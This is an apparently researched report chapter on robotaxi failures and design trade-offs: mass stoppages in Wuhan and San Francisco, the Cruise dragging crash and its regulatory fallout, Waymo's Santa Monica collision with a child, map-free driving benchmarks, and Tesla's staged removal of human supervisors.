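A fleet can also stop because of a fault in the driving system or the computers that support it. On the night of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, part of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) quoted a traffic police officer as saying that the stoppage affected at least 100 cars.

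TechNode reported that the emergency buttons in the cars didn't work, customer hotlines were busy and some passengers called the police. Other vehicles ran into the backs of stalled robotaxis. Police and company staff went from car to car until the early hours to get the passengers out, but nobody was injured.

The events in Wuhan and San Francisco had different causes, but both exposed the same weakness in the safe stop. Stopping in a lane is often a reasonable last resort for a single car that can't handle a situation, because other drivers can go around it and someone will soon retrieve it. When a hundred cars stop this way, they can block the roads that recovery crews need.

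### Waymo's changes and the earthquake argument

Waymo responded to the blackout mainly by reducing the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives cars there the reason for the dark traffic lights. At the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that these cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (quoted in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An alert also warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase. Waymo also said at the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems. It would not say when it would add enough capacity to improve its response times.

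In the queue example, cutting the share of cars that ask for help from 30% to 5% reduces the number of workers needed from thirty to five, which should help far more than hiring a few extra people. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo on similar grounds in Mass Transit, saying the cars could have avoided the traffic jams if they had been free to act without the human check. The thousands of successful crossings support his argument. Still, Waymo introduced the check as a precaution, and a car that no longer asks must judge whether a crowd of pedestrians leaves it room to go. The company has not published how often workers told cars to wait at dark lights, which would show how many mistakes the check prevented.

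The repair is also specific to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo's cars again blocked traffic. This time some of them ran out of battery while idling in the jam, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Information about why a traffic light is dark does not help with that problem. Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that the controls for emergency workers to move the cars by hand had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In Austin, being able to move the car by hand had kept the blocked ambulance from becoming a serious problem.

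Lurie asked for proof that robotaxi fleets can handle large-scale incidents. Just after the blackout, Koopman had already argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that a company that fails in a power cut should have to prove it can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, wanted federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman and Cummings both said that companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size.

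The argument about fleet size is strong. In December, one stop in 25 required someone to retrieve the car, for a total of about 63 retrievals. At that rate, a fleet five times as large would have needed more than 300, on streets with even less room for recovery crews. More remote workers would not help with cars they can't move. A larger company can employ more recovery crews, but an earthquake would slow them all at once.

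An earthquake would also present many unfamiliar hazards at once. SFMTA expects gas leaks, fires and damage to the routes that people and emergency vehicles would use. Mobile networks may fail too, and then cars could not send requests and extra staff could not help them. Waymo says that its cars can find a place to pull over without a connection, but this would be harder on a street full of rubble and people leaving on foot.

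Keeping the cars off the roads only partly solves the problem. Waymo could take its cars off the Bay Area's streets before the November storms, but earthquakes can't be forecast. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that temporary restrictions could help during some big events, but that hospital staff and night workers still need to travel in difficult conditions.

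SFMTA has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with each company's fleet, and to make companies test them with the city in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on real roads. A road exercise could involve cutting the remote connection to a group of cars and timing how long they take to clear a route for a fire engine. That would test the cars, the hotline and the recovery crews together before a real emergency such as an earthquake.

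## Two pedestrian collisions: San Francisco 2023 and Santa Monica 2026

Cities want stalled robotaxis out of the way quickly, and emergency crews don't have to move a car that pulls over by itself. But pulling over is dangerous if the driving system is wrong about what has just happened. On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

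Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the state's utilities commission, with parts of Exponent's report blacked out. Exponent, which relied on data from Cruise, identified limits in the system's design and an error in its map as causes. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

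### A collision in the next lane

Shortly before 9:30 p.m., the empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and into the Nissan's, where she stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

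The table counts time from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 6.6 m from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The driving system orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
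| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the system correctly predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. But Koopman (2024) argued in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that accelerating towards someone on a crosswalk may have broken California's traffic rules and that it leaves less time to react to a surprise.

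Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise system's predicted paths for the two were already consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route and found none, so the likely crash a few feet away did not affect the car's speed. After the Nissan hit her, the system tracked the woman only intermittently, and it finally braked for an unidentified object in the road.

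Exponent calculated that a braking command at the moment the pedestrian landed in the lane would have avoided contact. The system issued the command half a second later. That calculation is hard to reconcile with Exponent's summary, which concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit her, two seconds before she landed.

Exponent also thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, since people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. That conclusion holds for most of this range. When the Nissan struck her, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from the point where it then hit her. With firm braking, a driver who responded in two seconds would have stopped about three metres short of that point, while one who took two and a half seconds would have hit her at a reduced speed.

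Koopman objected that the report keeps changing its standard of comparison. It treats the car as a highly capable robot when the car accelerates towards a pedestrian based on a confident prediction that she will be gone. But it defends the car's failure to brake in time by comparing it with a human driver, who couldn't have done so either. That defence is weak because companies often cite fast reactions as a reason to expect robotaxis to be safer than people.

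### How the safe stop made things worse

Cruise's software had several ways of stopping the car after a collision, and the choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. A frontal impact with a pedestrian should have triggered an emergency stop, after which the car stayed where it was. After a side impact, which the software classified as less severe, the car was supposed to pull over, out of traffic.

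The software determined the point of impact from the woman's tracked position just before contact. By then, she was so close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore wrongly placed her beside the car and directed the car to pull over.

This choice resulted from the collision software misjudging where she was. The software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so better recognition of pedestrians would not have corrected the choice.

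The car was also already in the outermost lane, where the routine was supposed to take it. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the error about the impact.

Once the car was moving, its sensors picked up further evidence that something was wrong. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the system detected them only briefly and did not identify them. Her body resisted the car's motion, and one wheel spun. The software registered the resulting mismatch between the wheels as a fault in the car itself and stopped the car after 20 feet. If it had not registered a fault, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to Koopman's reading of the Quinn Emanuel report.

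Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults, such as a failing sensor, because a car at the roadside is less likely to be hit from behind. But it is safe only if the few metres between the car and the kerb are clear. After a collision with a person, they may not be, and the car's sensors may not detect this because they cover the area under and next to the car poorly. Koopman concluded that a car should not move after such a crash until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be underneath.

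The car could have asked Cruise's remote assistance staff for help, as it was connected to them within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after it first stopped. On slightly delayed video, the staff saw the woman land on the bonnet, and they heard the bumps, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman's follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Waiting for remote workers caused traffic jams during the San Francisco blackout, but a blocked lane is a minor problem when the car has just hit a person.

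Koopman suspected that public pressure had influenced the design. Less than two months before the crash, a long line of stalled Cruise cars had clogged streets in San Francisco's North Beach district. Criticism for leaving its cars in the road would give Cruise a strong reason to make them move quickly.

### The loss of Cruise's permit and business

A bystander, not the staff in the remote centre, called the emergency services. Cruise first classified the crash as minor. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the company was preoccupied with news reports that blamed its car and left out the Nissan. In meetings that day with NHTSA and California's DMV, employees played or tried to play a video of the whole event and relied on it to "speak for itself". Poor internet connections interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

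On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of failing to disclose the car's second movement. Cruise then stopped driverless operations in every city and recalled 950 driving systems. It said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The chief executive resigned, and in December the company cut 24% of its workforce.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but did not find that employees had set out to mislead them. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Later events also cast doubt on the firm's conclusion. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or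 influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The record was a written crash report that omitted the dragging, and Cruise did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. The company agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of conditions, during which prosecutors could revive the charge. NHTSA also imposed a consent order over the incomplete reports.

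GM stopped funding its Cruise robotaxi business on 10 December 2024 (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). It had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016 (Reuters, 2024, *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*). GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. It did not cite the crash, though losing the permit in Cruise's home city probably hurt the business.

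### A child between stopped cars

Waymo's car did much better after the impact in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school surveillance camera.

At about 8:30 a.m., the car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, turned left and headed north on 24th Street with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the street between it and the large SUV ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

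The car stopped almost immediately and stayed there. A remote worker in Michigan contacted the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. This is close to what Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash. The NTSB has not yet explained what the worker checked before the car moved.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened investigation PE26001 five days after the collision, describes the SUV as double-parked. The NTSB later reported that the SUV was in the queue at the stop sign. The difference matters a little, because a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time strongly suggests that children may be about to get out. NHTSA also noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

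### Reacting quickly and approaching slowly

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and cut the car's speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its peer-reviewed model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

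A simple calculation shows where the difference comes from. A car that brakes at a constant rate a, from speed v to speed u, covers the distance

d = (v² − u²) / 2a.

With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car takes about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. If both drivers brake equally hard, the modelled human starts braking 2.3 metres later than Waymo. At 17 mph, that distance means Waymo reacts about 0.3 seconds sooner in this comparison.

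A car braking from 12 mph needs only 2.1 metres to stop. The next table combines the two effects. It assumes the child comes into view when the car is 4.4 metres from the point of contact. The first two delays are chosen to match Waymo's figures for its car and for the modelled human, and the third represents a distracted driver.

| Delay before braking | Approaching at 17 mph | Approaching at 12 mph |
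|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Hits the child at 6 mph | Stops 1.8 m short |
| 0.4 seconds | Hits the child at 14 mph | Stops 0.2 m short |
| 1 second | Hits the child at 17 mph | Hits the child at 12 mph |

At 12 mph, even the slower-reacting human stops in time, while the Waymo car at 17 mph does not. Fast reactions still matter, because a distracted driver hits the child at either speed (last row). But a system with excellent reactions can still approach too fast, and improving either its reactions or its choice of speed does not improve the other.

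The car could have been going faster than 12 mph, up to about 15.9 mph, and still have stopped before reaching the girl if it had braked at the same point and equally hard. Stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed, and the distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph is proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, whose square root is about 15.9. This holds for any constant braking rate, but it depends on Waymo's rounded speeds. A slower car would also have arrived later. The girl had already crossed most of the car's path when it hit her, so a fraction of a second might have been enough for her to get clear.

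### Whether 17 mph was too fast

The car hit the girl in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The published figures don't establish whether it had been speeding moments before, though Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argued that it probably had. The car had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. It could have left the school zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph before it braked, with a gentle acceleration of less than 1 metre per second squared. The car's speed record would show whether it had exceeded the school limit.

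Even if the car obeyed the speed limit, it may not have been careful enough. NHTSA is asking whether it "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison can't settle this, because it puts the modelled human driver in the same situation as the car, apparently including the same approach speed. An attentive person who had just dropped off a passenger at a school might have driven past the queue more slowly, and the model leaves out that possibility. A single crash also can't show whether Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, which is a separate question.

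Slowing down in advance is also a different technical problem from braking for a visible child. Until the girl emerged, the perception system had no pedestrian to detect and the prediction system had no path to forecast. The car would have to infer from the school, the time and the queue that someone might be hidden in a gap. The planner could assume that a child might step out of each gap, and choose a speed at which the car could still stop. A network trained on recorded human driving may learn to slow down this way, but only to the extent that the recorded drivers did.

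This caution has a practical limit. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and the same hard braking, a car could drive no faster than about 10 mph if it had to stop for a child who appears two metres ahead, or 7 mph for one who appears one metre ahead. A robotaxi that drove this slowly past every parked car would be nearly useless and would hold up everyone behind it. Slowing down near a school at drop-off time causes much less delay, since passing a 100-metre queue at 12 mph instead of 17 takes only about five seconds longer. There was good reason to slow down in Santa Monica, because the warning signs were plain and driving only about 1 mph slower might have prevented the collision.

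NHTSA's investigation also covers how the system is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB had published a conclusion by early December 2026. The Straits Times mentioned the NHTSA investigation in November but reported no outcome. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the crash among the agency's ongoing cases. The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations.

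## Driving where there is no detailed map

Many robotaxis rely on detailed maps accurate to within centimetres. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023 would probably have stayed where it was if its map had labelled the edge of the lane correctly. Other developers, notably Wayve and Tesla, want to do without detailed maps, because a car that doesn't need one could in principle drive on any road.

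### What a detailed map contains

A detailed map helps a car work out its position. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, and it gets worse between tall buildings. The car therefore compares its lidar scan with a stored 3D survey of the street to find the position and heading at which the two match best. Between these comparisons, wheel sensors and gyroscopes track its movement.

The car's estimate of its position has to be precise because lanes are narrow. A car 2 m wide in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m to spare on each side. If its estimated position is off by 0.5 m, it may have only 0.25 m left on one side while the software calculates 0.75 m. If the sideways errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, they almost never exceed the 0.75 m margin, but with a standard deviation of 50 cm they exceed it 13% of the time. The effect of an error in heading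 grows with distance. If the heading is wrong by one degree, everything on the map 50 m ahead shifts sideways by 50 × tan 1°, or 0.87 m, which is enough to make a pedestrian standing on the kerb appear to be in the road. Where the lane lines are visible, the car can correct such errors by steering between them.

The map also records which lanes connect across a junction and which signal governs each lane. Suppose a car waiting to turn left faces two green lights and a red one. If the map links the red light to the left-turn lane, the car waits. Without that link, the car has to infer which light applies to its lane from the lights' positions and shapes, and a mistake could send it into oncoming traffic.

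Some of this information is out of the sensors' view. In an example from Waymo (2020), a vehicle approaches a junction from the side, and Waymo's map shows that it has a stop sign. The system therefore predicts that the vehicle will stop and can react early if it is coming too fast. The map can also hold local rules. In San Francisco, cars generally may not exceed 10 mph when passing a bus stopped at one of the city's marked boarding areas, so Waymo's map includes those areas.

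### Preparing for a new city

To map a city, Waymo's staff drive cars with sensors down each street. Software turns the recordings into a map, which the company tests before sharing with the fleet. Waymo's staff also learn local rules from officials and traffic engineers. The survey can also reveal odd situations, such as the hundreds of mannequins outside shops in Los Angeles' Fashion District, which a car might mistake for pedestrians about to cross.

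Mapping is only one stage of preparing for a new city. In London, Waymo tested its cars on a closed course, had local professionals drive them for tens of thousands of miles and trained the system in a simulation of the city. In April 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that the cars were starting to drive themselves with specialists behind the wheel. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares the system's performance in each new city with a proven baseline, retrains it where local conditions cause trouble and validates the result. The Next Web's *Waymo is coming to Munich, with commercial service targeted for late 2027* (2026) reported that mapping in Munich was due to start in late summer 2026 and public rides in late 2027.

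Waymo wrote in November 2025 that it had fewer local differences to train for with each new city. San Antonio was one of five cities where it was about to start driving without a human. About five months later, a flood there swept one of its cars into a creek. Waymo's claim could still be true, because a city with ordinary streets can have dangerous weather a few times a year, and a short validation period can easily miss it. Waymo doesn't always have to wait for the local weather, though. According to Quartz (2026), it prepared for Denver's winter by driving in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York.

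### Finding and repairing stale maps

Roads can change after Waymo maps them, so its cars compare live sensor data with the stored map. When a car detects a difference, it can reroute and alert the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. For a lasting change, such as a new crosswalk, the car uploads its recordings and the company updates the map. Waymo has automated most of this process, though its mapping team checks some changes.

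One car's observation is often too little evidence to justify changing the map. Suppose one stop sign in a thousand has disappeared since the survey, and a car's perception system misses 5% of the signs that are still there. After one car fails to detect a sign, the chance that the sign is gone is only 2%. That chance rises to 29% after a second car fails to detect it and 89% after a third. These figures assume that the cars' errors are independent. If the same parked lorry hid the sign from all three cars, the third report adds almost no evidence.

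Fleet reports also come too late for the first car, which has to handle the changed road with a map that is wrong.

### Building a map while driving

A car without a detailed map can build a rough one as it goes. A neural network combines the camera images into a view from above and draws the lane lines, road edges and crossings, then repeats this as the car moves. An ordinary navigation map can show that the car should turn left in 200 metres, but its lines may be metres off, so the network still has to find the turning lane. The network also has to infer anything hidden behind a lorry or a bend.

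Researchers often test such networks on nuScenes, a public collection of about 1,000 short recordings from Boston and Singapore. *MapLightning* (2026) puts the overlap between training and testing roads at 79.4% in the original division of the data, counting locations within 5 metres of each other as overlapping. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) pointed out that a network can do well on such a test by recognising a place and recalling its map, which does not help on a new road.

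*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) compiles results for three networks, scored from 0 to 100 on how accurately they draw the road. Their scores fell by more than half, from between 55 and 63 on the original division of the data to between 22 and 27 when researchers trained and tested them on separate roads.

Aerial photographs may help. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) combines them with the car's own sensor data and scored 54.7 on separate roads, for an area of 60 by 30 metres. That is about twice the score of the other networks, though the systems may also differ in other ways. But aerial photographs can be out of date, and they don't show what lies under a bridge.

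### Driving models that remember the roads

Poor maps do not always lead to poor driving, so Poh and colleagues also tested how well end-to-end models plan a path. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark with recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. A model sees one moment of a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds, which earn a score of

N × D × A.

N falls if the car causes a collision, D is zero if the car leaves the drivable area, and A is an average for progress, comfort and distance from danger. A plan that leaves the drivable area therefore scores zero, even if the ride is smooth.

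In the standard version of the benchmark, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The researchers drew new boundaries so that training and test roads no longer overlapped, though every city still appeared in both sets. They then compared models trained on the old and new divisions, using 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. The old models' training data might have included other recordings of the same places, but the new models' data did not.

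| Model | Average score, old division | Average score, separate roads | Scenes scoring zero, old division | Scenes scoring zero, separate roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| LTF (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Baseline without sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

The averages fell by only a few points, but the share of complete failures doubled for two of the models. For a car without a supervisor, the increase in complete failures matters more than the drop in the averages.

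The old models outperformed the new ones almost entirely on streets they had driven in training. The old version of DiffusionDrive led by 6.9 points on those streets and by 0.7 elsewhere. The old models had also learned the layout of these streets. About 65% of the area around the car was out of view, but DiffusionDrive drew the road there almost as accurately as the road it could see. The old models still did better when the researchers stopped training the models to draw maps.

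A model that receives no detailed map can therefore still have a kind of map stored in its network. Like an ordinary map, it can go out of date, but it is harder to maintain because engineers can't look up a lane in the network and correct it.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache reached a different conclusion in *Driving on Memory* (2026). They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested it there on a newer version of NAVSIM, which adds artificial images from positions off the recorded path. DrivoR's score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and used ordinary recordings, DiffusionDrive and LTF lost about 11 points there. The baseline without sensors also lost 3.3 points, so recognising places cannot explain the whole drop.

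The two experiments used different models and different tests, so we can't tell from them how much memory matters on a real street. Still, the evidence from Poh and colleagues that models remember places is hard to dismiss, because the gap between the two versions nearly disappears on streets that neither had visited.

Löwens and colleagues also found that information about the road layout raises scores considerably on this kind of test. DrivoR scored 93.7 with its cameras. When they replaced the camera images with memories of up to ten earlier drives nearby, which gave the model no view of current traffic, it still scored 91.1. It scored 86.6 with a detailed map in place of the cameras, and 72.9 with only the car's own motion and a driving command. The test lasts four seconds, and the car's initial speed and braking often reveal what the human driver was about to do.

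On longer simulated routes with difficult traffic, the version driving from memory scored 34.7, while the version with cameras scored 61.0. Knowing the road is enough for many routine scenes, but the car still has to see a vehicle that has just pulled out.

### Moving a model to another city

Roads in the same city share traffic rules and road markings. A move from Boston to Singapore is harder, partly because cars in Singapore drive on the left. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a model called SparseDrive only on Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. The model's average path error rose from 0.61 m to between 1.06 and 1.32 m, and its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Letting the model adapt during the test removed 10% to 36% of the added path error.

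Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, found a way to use a map for training. They first trained a model to imitate human drivers in Boston. In simulated Singapore traffic, it reached its goal 42% of the time. They then gave it practice on Singapore's lane map, using only the speed limits and rough traffic density as further information. Copies of the model drove among one another, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The training maximised

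reward − λ × D,

where D measures how far the model had moved from its original Boston habits and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Without the penalty, the model might have learned to reach its goals in ways no human would drive. After practice on 25,600 generated scenarios, its success rate rose above 90%, and its driving also became more like that of people in Singapore.

The lane map therefore contained much of the information the model lacked. The result has limits, since each test scenario lasted nine seconds and the model received the positions of roads and vehicles directly rather than having to find them in camera images.

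Variety in training also matters. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested three methods trained in a single simulated town. In four other towns, they completed on average between 6% and 14% of their tasks. That is an extreme case, and developers who avoid detailed maps expect to do much better by training on many cities.

### Wayve, Tesla and Mobileye in unfamiliar cities

The British company Wayve ran the best-documented test of this idea in 2025, when it drove one model through 90 cities in 90 days without detailed maps or retraining. A human supervised all of the more than 10,000 hours of driving, according to Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025). Wayve had no earlier data for 14% of the cities, or about 13. The total later reached more than 500 cities, again without tuning the model for each city, according to an announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

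The tour showed that one model can cope with a wide range of roads, but Wayve's account does not include how many times the supervisors had to step in. At an average of 20 mph, 10,000 hours is 200,000 miles, which Waymo's fleet covered in less than a day in late 2025. Even if no dangerous error had occurred in that distance, the true rate could still be as high as one every 67,000 miles, at the usual 95% confidence level.

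Wayve has some evidence that training on varied data helps. When it expanded to Germany after training on British and American data, its model performed three times better there than it had at first in the United States, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. This relative figure doesn't show how close the model was to driving without human supervision.

Journalists have seen safety operators intervene in two demonstrations. In Detroit, the operator took over after a construction worker gestured at the car at a junction (Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road*, 2025). In London, an operator briefly took control near Big Ben two days before Wayve and Uber opened their service to the public in September 2026 (The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*). The Detroit case would have been difficult even with a detailed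 map, because maps don't include workers' gestures.

The London service also has a human supervisor behind the wheel. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the law requires one because the cars have private hire licences. Britain created a separate permit for driverless taxis in May, but Wayve's service did not use it. The supervisor's presence therefore doesn't prove that the software needs supervision, but Wayve has not yet shown that the software can drive safely without it.

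Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also works on roads that have not been mapped in detail. Private owners use it in many cities but have to supervise it. Tesla has begun to remove the human supervisor only in its robotaxi service.

Mobileye takes a middle course by building its map from data that customers' cars collect. Cars fitted with its cameras upload compact descriptions of the lanes and signs they pass, and its software combines them. This avoids the cost of sending survey cars down every street and keeps the map of busy roads up to date, but the map of quiet roads is updated less often. Mobileye's test drives in cities such as Munich and Detroit had safety drivers.

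### Unpaved and off-road driving

Wayve's tour included tractor trails in rural Italy, which have no lane lines but usually have a visible route. In open country, a car first has to determine whether it can cross the ground. Tall grass may look as solid to lidar as a low wall, even though the car can drive through the grass.

Ditches are harder still. When a sensor at height h looks across a ditch of width w from a distance d, it can see only the top part of the far wall, to a depth of

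h × w / d.

At 30 mph on loose ground, a vehicle may need about 29 metres to stop. From that distance, a sensor 2 metres up can see only the top 7 cm of the far wall of a ditch 1 metre wide, and it may see none of it if grass covers the edge.

The US military research agency DARPA has worked on this problem for more than 20 years. In its 2004 desert race, no driverless vehicle completed more than about 7 of the 142 miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford University's winning car used lasers to find safe ground nearby, then used its camera to look for similar ground further ahead. The organisers gave every team a list of route points, so the cars did not have to find their own way across the desert.

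DARPA's later RACER programme moved on to rougher ground with trees, slopes and hidden ditches. In trials in Texas in 2023, its vehicles drove several miles at a time on closed land, unsupervised and with nobody aboard. Damage to a military vehicle in an empty field is acceptable in a test, so success there is weak evidence that a taxi could carry passengers down a farm track.

### The dispute over maps

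Wayve's *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* argues that a system without detailed maps can expand easily to new roads and cities. Such a system avoids the cost of surveying roads and updating maps, and it can't fail because a map is missing or wrong. Koopman notes that detailed maps can be imperfect and may not exist for some places.

Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars treat the map as one more input alongside the sensors. The map helps when visibility is poor, and it leaves the onboard computer more capacity for whatever is new or moving. Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, also criticised competitors for relying on single end-to-end systems, and told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

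A second source of information is valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that the map is wrong for one lane in 1,000 and perception for one in 100. If the errors are independent, both are wrong for only one lane in 100,000. But they disagree on about one lane in 91, and the system must then choose between them. The map is right in about nine out of ten of these disagreements, so a system that learns from experience will tend to trust the map. This is dangerous at a closed freeway lane, where the errors are no longer independent because the map and the old painted lines can both mislead the car.

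This favours using maps, provided the car can also drive safely when they are wrong. A company whose car can't do so depends on its maps, even if it calls them something else. Wayve's system has to drive without a map from the start, which is an advantage on roads that have changed, but it lacks a useful check on all other roads.

Cost is a weaker argument against maps than it first appears, at least for robotaxis. A company without maps can start supervised driving in a new city sooner, but it still has to learn local customs, such as the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light changes. It also has to test the car in local weather and train the fire department before it can remove the supervisor. A carmaker selling supervised driving to private owners across a continent doesn't have to do most of that work, and it saves much more by not having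 to map the roads.

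## Tesla's move from supervised to unsupervised driving

Tesla started with supervised driving in its customers' cars and is removing the human supervisor in stages, beginning with its own robotaxis. Its cars rely on cameras and have no lidar. Customers had driven more than 10 billion supervised miles by spring 2026, but those miles are weak evidence of how safely the software drives without a human supervisor.

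### Who was watching at each stage

In customers' cars, the driver supervises. In June 2025, Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitors, who were trained employees, still supervised the driving, but they sat in the front passenger seat, as TechSpot reported, and could reach only some of the controls.

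In January 2026, Tesla began taking the safety monitors out of some cars. It first moved them to a car that followed the robotaxi, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. On 3 September it began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger who sees a mistake coming cannot steer away from it.

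| Stage | Who watched | Cars | Miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' cars | The driver | Privately owned Teslas | More than 10 billion by spring 2026 |
| Austin robotaxis, from June 2025 | A monitor in the car | About a dozen at first | About 800,000 by early 2026 |
| Rides without a monitor, from January 2026 | Nobody in the car, at first a chase car | 970 robotaxis of all kinds registered in Texas by 25 October | 3.1 million by 18 October |
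| Cybercab rides, from September 2026 | Nobody in the car | 45 registered in Texas at launch, 463 by 25 October | Included in the 3.1 million |

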